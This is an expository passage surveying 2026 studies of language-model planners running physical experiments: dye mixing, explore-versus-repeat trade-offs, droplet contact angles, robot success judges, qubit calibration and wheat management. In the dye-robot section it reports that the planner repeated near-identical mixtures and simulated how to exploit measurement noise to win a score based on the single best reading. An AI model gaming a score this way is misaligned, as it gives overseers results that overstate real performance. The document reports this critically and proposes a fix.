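A real experiment includes physics that a simulator may leave out, but it usually gives the planner less information. Results are noisy and cover only what the instruments can measure. Trials take time and use up material, some mistakes damage equipment, and conditions drift. A failed run may also provide no evidence about the idea being tested.

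Suppose an engineer builds the 30 mm beam from the first example and loads it. The true deflection is 7.4 mm, but the gauge is typically off by 7%, so it may well show anything from 6.9 to 7.9 mm. The cube law then gives a depth between 33.4 and 35.0 mm instead of 34.2 mm, and a 33.4 mm beam would sink by 5.4 mm and fail. If the clamp in the wall slips, the gauge may show 12 mm, which is no evidence about the depth. Testing each new depth also requires building a new beam.

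The CRISPR and protein loops described earlier replayed recorded data, and the optical experiments were simulated, so none of those planners could break anything or run out of samples.

### A robot that mixes dyes

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with Bayesian optimisation on a real laboratory robot. The robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres. An instrument measures how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. The goal is to match the absorbance of a hidden target mixture. Each run tested 48 mixtures and took about four hours, without anyone stepping in.

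Claude Opus 5 was the planner, and it could write Python code between experiments. Each method ran once on each of three targets:

| Target | Mixtures until a match: Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures until a match: planner | Lowest error: Bayesian optimisation | Lowest error: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

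The planner matched every target sooner than Bayesian optimisation did, although the optimiser eventually got closer to the second one. With one run per target, some of this could be luck. The optimiser also chose its first 12 mixtures at random, while the planner began with equal parts of all the liquids and then tried each liquid alone. Absorbance rises roughly in proportion to the amount of dye, so those five measurements show most of how the mixtures behave. An optimiser with the same five starting points might have done much better.

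The prompt labelled the volumes x and the absorbances y, so the planner couldn't use any knowledge of colour. It could still use the standard curves that scientists fit to such data. On the third target, a straight-line fit failed because one of the readings levelled off, and the planner switched to curves that level off too. Those curves are still prior knowledge, though of a more general kind than knowledge of what a dye does.

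The experiment also shows two ways in which a physical verifier can mislead. On the second target, the two methods ended with visibly different colours that the instrument could not distinguish, because their absorbances were similar at the three measured wavelengths. The score also rewarded lucky readings, because it counted only the single best one. Once the planner attributed the remaining error to noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. On the third target, it also ran simulations to work out how best to exploit the noise, without success. Scoring the average of several fresh measurements of the final mixture would remove this incentive.

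### How often the better candidate loses

Suppose two candidates have true values of 100 and 95, and each reading has a typical error of 7.3% of the true value. The errors have standard deviations of $\sigma_1 = 7.3$ and $\sigma_2 = 6.9$. If the lab measures each candidate $n$ times and compares the averages, the better one loses with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

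where $d = 5$ is the true difference and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Readings of each candidate | Total measurements | Better candidate loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% |
| 2 | 4 | 24% |
| 4 | 8 | 16% |
| 8 | 16 | 8% |
| 16 | 32 | 2% |

Repeats help, but slowly, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. Getting the risk of choosing the worse candidate below 5% takes 11 readings of each, or 22 measurements. A lab limited to 60 measurements would use more than a third of them to choose between 100 and 95, when it might have used them to find a candidate with a value of 110. If the second candidate's value were 80, it would win a single comparison less than 2% of the time, so a repeat would hardly be worthwhile.

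### New candidates or repeats?

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tests how language models make this trade-off in a simulated laboratory campaign with known true values. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 160,000 candidates. The planner orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, then names one winner.

The candidates' values come from three sources, called *landscapes*. The grid is artificial. Each letter contributes a score that also depends on the next letter, and a candidate's value is the average of its four scores. GB1 and PhoQ are published measurements of real proteins in which four positions vary. Karim and Keon scrambled the letters so that no model could answer from memory.

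Only the top 7% of candidates work. The harness rejects an order for any other candidate, and the planner loses the measurement if three replacements also fail. About 15% of valid measurements return nothing. The noise of 7.3% comes from the original GB1 experiment, which counted an average of 557 DNA reads per variant before a selection step and 285 after it. Random counting error alone then gives a relative error of

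$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{557} + \frac{1}{285}} \approx 0.073.$$

Five language models ran without tools. The last row shows the baseline, a simple program. In each round, it re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times and uses the remaining measurements to try one-letter changes to that candidate. The highest possible value for a winner is 8.76 on every landscape.

| | Grid: repeats | Grid: winner | GB1: repeats | GB1: winner | PhoQ: repeats | PhoQ: winner |
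|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

Three models spent most of their budget on repeats. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements on the grid, where in 78% of campaigns it chose a winner it had measured only once. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, did best on the proteins, but its lead over the simple program could be due to chance.

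These models apparently repeated so many measurements because most of the new candidates they could think of were rejected. Caution about noise doesn't seem to be the reason, since the same three models still repeated at least half of their measurements when every reading was exact. A running summary of their results hardly changed their behaviour, but a list of ten untried candidates cut repeats on the grid by 18 to 31 percentage points. The list also raised the scores of the GB1 winners from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

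Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was harder to fix. Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns and used the last round to re-test its top three candidates. Re-testing recovered only about 23% of what the model had lost by choosing the wrong winner, because by then it had dozens of candidates with one reading each, too many to re-test in one round.

The right number of repeats depends on the noise and on how close the best candidates are. The researchers ran the simple program with zero to four repeats per round at five noise levels, including half, twice and eight times the real assay's. The second column gives the distance between the best candidate and the tenth best, in standard deviations of the noise:

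| Landscape | Distance between best and tenth best | Best number of repeats per round at the assay's noise | Noise at which repeats start to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.32 | 1 of 4 | Already pay at the assay's noise |
| GB1 | 2.95 | 0 | About 8 times the assay's |
| PhoQ | 6.80 | 0 | About 4 times the assay's |

By the formula above, the best candidate on the grid ranks below the tenth best in a single comparison about 41% of the time, compared with 2% on GB1. Repeats start to help at lower noise on PhoQ than on GB1, even though the top PhoQ candidates are further apart, so the closeness of the top candidates doesn't fully explain when repeats help.

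These numbers shouldn't be used directly to plan laboratory experiments. In the simulation, readings don't drift, and testing a new candidate takes no more effort than repeating a measurement. In a real lab, someone has to make each new candidate before testing it, and a repeat can also reveal that an instrument has shifted, so more repeats may be worthwhile. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error. Turning reasoning on made only a modest difference for the two models tested, but a planner with tools might explicitly calculate the trade-off between repeats and new candidates.

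### A failed run is not a bad result

Repeating an experiment can't correct a result that the harness records wrongly. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), Möller, Bai and colleagues had a language model set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation on two laboratory platforms. In the first task, a robot mixed ethanol and a detergent with water, placed a droplet on a surface and photographed it. The goal was a *contact angle* (the angle at which the droplet meets the surface) of 65° ± 1°.

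The program that the language model wrote for the campaign recorded every failure as 180°, a very bad result that means the droplet doesn't spread at all. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make because its limit was about 50%. After that, the optimiser's next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, at 30 to 36% ethanol, happened because a backlight had shifted slightly and the software couldn't find the droplet's outline. The program recorded 180° for these mixtures too, although they were close to the best ones found so far.

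The planner identified the mistake when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign that kept the 18 valid measurements and retried each failed measurement up to twice before treating it as missing. The best angle fell from 71.4° at the start to 68.1°. The planner then chose the most ethanol the robot could supply for one last experiment and got 67.8°, the best result. The false penalties had therefore pushed the search away from the right region. The planner concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°.

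A harness can prevent this by reporting "impossible", "measurement failed" and "poor result" as separate outcomes, much as the building energy loop does. It may also need to report on the equipment. A human experimentalist found the backlight, but that information never reached the planner.

The second platform spent five days running experiments on a light-driven chemical reaction. The best yield rose from 30.0% in the six starting experiments to 58.8% after 23 valid ones. Faults in the analysis spoiled three more runs. Möller and colleagues report that this cost less than a campaign directed by people and used much less starting material. Bayesian optimisation chose every experiment after the first six, so the result supports combining it with a language model rather than relying on the language model's own choices.

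Möller and colleagues also describe an earlier catalyst search in which a language model chose the experiments directly. With the same budget of 160 experiments, human experts tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two model runs. The model also made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. But the experts spent 34.7 hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the model.

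### When the world gives no verdict

A laboratory instrument returns a number, but a robot that closes its gripper gets no signal that it has picked up the cup. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate vision-language model that checks the scene after every attempt to handle an object. This model receives the camera images and a description of what success should look like, but not the planner's reasoning.

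This judge was right on 93.3% of 90 moments from three real robots. All its errors were false successes. It accepted 6.7% of failed actions and 13.3% of unfinished ones. This is the harmful kind of error because the robot then moves on without the object.

An imperfect judge can still help a lot. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, $\alpha$ the judge's accuracy and $k$ the maximum number of attempts. The robot tries again whenever the judge reports a failure, which happens with probability $r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$. The chance of a success that the judge also recognises is then

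$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.93$ and $k = 5$, the probability of success is 0.98 per step. A five-step task then succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 33% without retries. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is optimistic when a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for example by knocking a cup onto the floor. In trials on a real robot, the full system had the highest success rate at all three levels of difficulty. The systems it outperformed included a planner with the same tools but no verdict on its last action.

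### Rehearsing in simulation

A simulator can prepare a planner for hardware if it reproduces some of these difficulties. *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) simulates a superconducting quantum chip. Its qubits, the circuits that hold quantum information, drift in frequency and other properties, so engineers must keep measuring them and readjusting the control pulses.

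Each simulated measurement takes a realistic amount of time, from about 21 seconds for a simple scan to eight minutes for one involving two qubits, and the chip drifts during that time. While the planner works on one qubit, its recorded values for the others go out of date, and its notebook marks old values that may need checking. Every measurement comes with a plot and a fit quality, $r^2$. The planner may trust a fit of 0.9 or above, should verify one between 0.5 and 0.9, and should normally reject anything lower.

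After each calibration, a second model call reads the signs of trouble and proposes a short note about this chip. The harness then holds the chip's state fixed and runs the planner on it twice, once with the old notes and once with the new ones. Over six rounds with a tight limit on measurements, the worst accuracy of a two-qubit operation was 0.787 with notes and 0.678 without. This probably overstates the gain a little, because the planner's results vary between runs and the harness kept only notes that did better in the comparison.

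Tripathy and Krishnan planted 12 kinds of hardware fault and found none that a note clearly helped the planner overcome. The planner either corrected the fault anyway by measuring again or could not repair it.

An engineer can't freeze a real chip and rewind its drift, so they would have to test the two notes one after the other, or write a note from one part of the chip and test it on another. Tripathy and Krishnan haven't tried either approach on a real device. *Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes a language agent that calibrated a real 112-qubit processor, using procedures taken from experienced engineers.

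Real measurements can also improve the simulator. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, the loop adjusts eight simulator settings until the simulator's output matches measurements of trenches that engineers have etched. With the original settings, the simulator's depth predictions for trenches left out of the calibration were off by 85% under one recipe and 82% under another. Calibration reduced these errors to 2.5% and 0.8%.

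Ten measured trenches worked nearly as well as 14. The combined error in depth and wall angle on unseen trenches was 1.46 with six measured trenches, 0.38 with ten and 0.32 with 14. The language model also helped, although each variant ran only once. After ten rounds, the error on the trenches used for fitting was 1.86 with random search, 0.77 when the model proposed half of the candidates, and 0.40 with the full method. The average error in wall angle fell to about 0.85°, but this is less impressive because the real walls under the first recipe all lay between 88.7° and 91.6°, so always guessing 90° might have done about as well.

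### One run that lasts 241 days

Some physical processes take so long that a planner gets only one attempt. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) studied this with wheat, though only in a crop simulator. On each of 241 days, the agents read 15 values, including the weather, soil moisture, available nutrients and grain weight. They could then do nothing or apply one of four amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water. GPT-5.6 Luna filled four roles: summarising the situation, choosing an action, revising the amount and reviewing the outcome.

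The comparison was a reinforcement-learning controller that had practised for about a million simulated days at one site, with one year's weather.

| | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar site: language-model agents | 4,152 | 68 | 21 |
| Familiar site: trained controller | 5,976 | 554 | 141 |
| New site: language-model agents | 6,519 | 98 | 28.5 |
| New site: trained controller | 110 | 632 | 113 |

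On the familiar site, the agents harvested 69% as much wheat with about an eighth of the nitrogen. At the new site, with different weather and soil, the trained controller lost almost the whole crop. This shows an advantage for agents that need no training, but a controller trained on many sites and years would be much harder to beat. The agents also received an exact daily figure for the nitrogen available to the plants, which few farmers have. Kaushik and colleagues plan to run tests on real plants next.

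### Limits the planner cannot override

A planner can't take fertiliser back out of a field the way it can undo a bad edit to a file. Loops that act on the physical world therefore need checks before an action as well as after it, and the most reliable checks are in ordinary software.

- *Hard limits.* Before one of Wang and colleagues' robots moves its base, the harness takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles. It shortens the movement or blocks it if there isn't enough room, and the planner can't skip this check. The chemistry platform compares each request with what the installed equipment can do. Its general description allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, for example, but the lamps had only five settings.
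- *Human approval.* On the same platform, a technician must confirm that the right vials are in the right places before any chemistry begins. Software can check a list of vials, but not whether someone has swapped two of them.
- *Abort rules.* The robot harness stops after too many failures, and the planner can ask the user when it is unsure. The droplet loop gives up on a measurement after two retries.

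A reviewer also needs the power to stop an action. In the wheat study, the agent that checks each decision can change the amount of fertiliser or water but can't cancel the treatment. A final software check catches invalid amounts, but a permitted dose of the wrong fertiliser would still go through.

Wang and colleagues call their safeguards an initial attempt. They haven't yet worked out how to limit the force a robot applies or keep it safe around people.
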